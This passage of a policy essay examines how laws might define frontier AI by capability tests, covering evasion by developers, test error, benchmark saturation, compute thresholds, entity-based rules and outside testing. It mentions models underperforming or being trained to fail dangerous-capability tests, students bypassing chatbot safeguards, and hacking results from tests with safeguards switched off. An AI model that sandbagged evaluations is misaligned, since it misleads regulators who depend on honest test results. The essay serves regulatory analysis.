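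Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the prompts, settings and tools for their tests. If a regulator got a much better result with the methods a developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. But Hobbhahn and colleagues don't try to get the best possible performance, because comparing models only requires testing them the same way. A law about cyberattacks, however, has to consider what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Models may also underperform when tested, even if the developer did nothing to cause it.

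**Splitting the system.** The startup could sell the bare model while an affiliate sells the software that lets it run code and search the web. The model alone completes six tasks and the software alone completes none, but together they complete 11. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) that regulators deciding whether a model is general-purpose should also consider the components around it. A legislature could require tests with the best commonly available tools, whoever sells them. It would also need to require retesting, since better tools may appear after the model's release.

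The startup could ask legislators to add "when used as intended" to the definition. Its model would then fall outside most of the Schedule, because its terms of service forbid hacking and the model refuses to help with it. Refusals protect people when they work, but users can get around many of them. The California committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students bypassed chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

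The 2023 executive order had the best approach to safeguards. Testers should turn them off to decide whether the law covers a model, and the regulator can then consider the safeguards when deciding whether the developer has done enough.

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the startup could release a copy that falls just below the threshold, completing nine tasks, and keep the stronger version for its own staff. If the released copy really is weaker, this is as benign as DJI's 249-gram drone. But a definition that applies only on release would not cover the stronger version.

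The startup could also train its model to fail these tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid this, and they expect reputation to discourage it because customers read the same benchmarks. The reputation argument is persuasive for programming tests but much less so for tests of dangerous abilities, because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens.

### How often an honest test is wrong

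Suppose nobody tries to avoid the definition, and the model has a true success rate of 55% on tasks of this kind. It should be covered, but it could still have a bad day. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, its chance of completing fewer than 10 out of 20 is:

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45²⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 9, or about 25%

A longer test is more reliable:

| True success rate | Correct result | Wrong on 20 tasks | Wrong on 200 tasks |
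|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Covered | 25% | 7% |
| 45% | Exempt | 41% | 9% |

The errors are larger for the weaker model because exactly half is enough to count.

A developer could exploit this by running the 20-task test three times and reporting only the lowest score, which would give the 55% model a 58% chance of appearing exempt. The law should therefore set the number of runs and use the average score. Even a 200-task test may be less precise than its size suggests, because a model that fails one password-cracking task will probably fail similar ones.

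### Tests that were out of date within about a year

A fixed set of tasks also becomes outdated quickly. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, QbitAI reported. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026.

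If a legislature had defined frontier AI in July 2025 as models that score at least 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, the definition would have covered no model at first. GPT-6 Astra would be far above that threshold. A 50% threshold on the Remote Labor Index would still have covered none of these models in November 2026, since even GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the index's freelance projects.

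Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and dropping a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. By mid-2025 they thought HumanEval, one of the four tests in their own formula, might be saturated. Six months may be too long, because the top FrontierMath score rose by an average of nearly seven points a month, a rate of about 40 points every six months.

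How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A relative definition such as the EU's needs tests that separate the best models from the rest, so a test that every leading model passes is useless for it. A definition based on a specific danger can still use such a test. If completing the Schedule means a model can help an amateur make a weapon, the law should cover every model that completes it, even if there are hundreds.

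Capabilities can also appear with little warning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any real company.

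A jump like this makes it easy for a regulator to classify the models, because sampling error hardly matters when one model always fails and the next always succeeds. It also makes it hard to prepare, because no one could tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's results on this test that its successor would need stronger security during its training.

### Compute first, capability tests later

One response is to use compute as a first filter and test capabilities afterwards. A developer that plans a very large training run would have to notify the regulator and secure the model before anyone knows what it can do. Tests near the end of training would then determine whether the heavier duties apply.

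But if the law exempts every model below the compute threshold from testing, the tests can only narrow the set of models it covers. Outsiders also have trouble checking which models exceed a compute threshold. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked only three models over 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The list didn't include Anthropic's Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Outsiders may have lacked an estimate of the compute used to train it.

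General benchmarks are cheap, so cost is a poor reason to exempt small models from them. It would be better to require developers to notify the regulator of models above a compute threshold, run a few inexpensive tests before releasing any sizeable general-purpose model, and arrange expert testing for weapons and hacking capabilities if either the notification or the tests raise concern. The regulator should also be able to order expert tests of a specialised model that does badly on the general ones. This would burden more developers than California's law does, but most would only have to run tests that many of them already run.

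### Covering the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

Many of the ways around the sample definition would then fail. The startup's choice of tasks, prompts and saved copies wouldn't affect whether the law covered it, and the law could apply to models the startup never releases. Some risks, such as weak security or poor oversight of what staff do with unreleased systems, also come more from the company than from any one model. A company that cut its research budget to get under a spending threshold would also fall behind its rivals.

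The main objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that a small company can make a dangerous model, especially if it builds on someone else's. Their approach makes sense if the worst risks come from the most advanced models and only a few rich companies can build those. That assumption is reasonable for new dangers but becomes weaker as a capability gets cheaper, because a startup may be able to do next year what only the leading laboratories can do this year. A law could cover large companies automatically and let a regulator add a smaller one whose model shows dangerous capabilities in tests.

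The US government has also acted against particular models without defining frontier AI. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Naming models is quick, but officials have to repeat the process for each new model.

### Who should run the tests?

When a law defines frontier AI by its capabilities, whoever runs the tests largely decides whom the law covers. Developers have generally resisted compulsory outside testing. They objected that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went beyond the AI Act by requiring it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

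The final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception could be hard to police, since the developer has an interest in finding its new model similar to an old one. American states have split on whether to require outside evaluation. CSIS found that fierce opposition led New York to drop it from the RAISE Act, and California added it to SB 53 and then took it out, but Illinois made it compulsory.

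Developers have practical arguments for testing their own models. They understand the models best, they can test during training, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another security risk. Few people are also qualified to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work. But the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

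Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, evaluate them itself, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena argues that access isn't enough, because developers also decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She wants a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them.

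In the United States, outside testing is mostly voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release. These agreements give officials useful experience, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

The most practical arrangement is probably for developers to run the routine tests and publish their methods, while a regulator repeats a sample of them and uses its own result when the model does better in the repeat. This would catch tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, without requiring outsiders to test everything. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to get more out of a model than its developer did. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for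 qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations.
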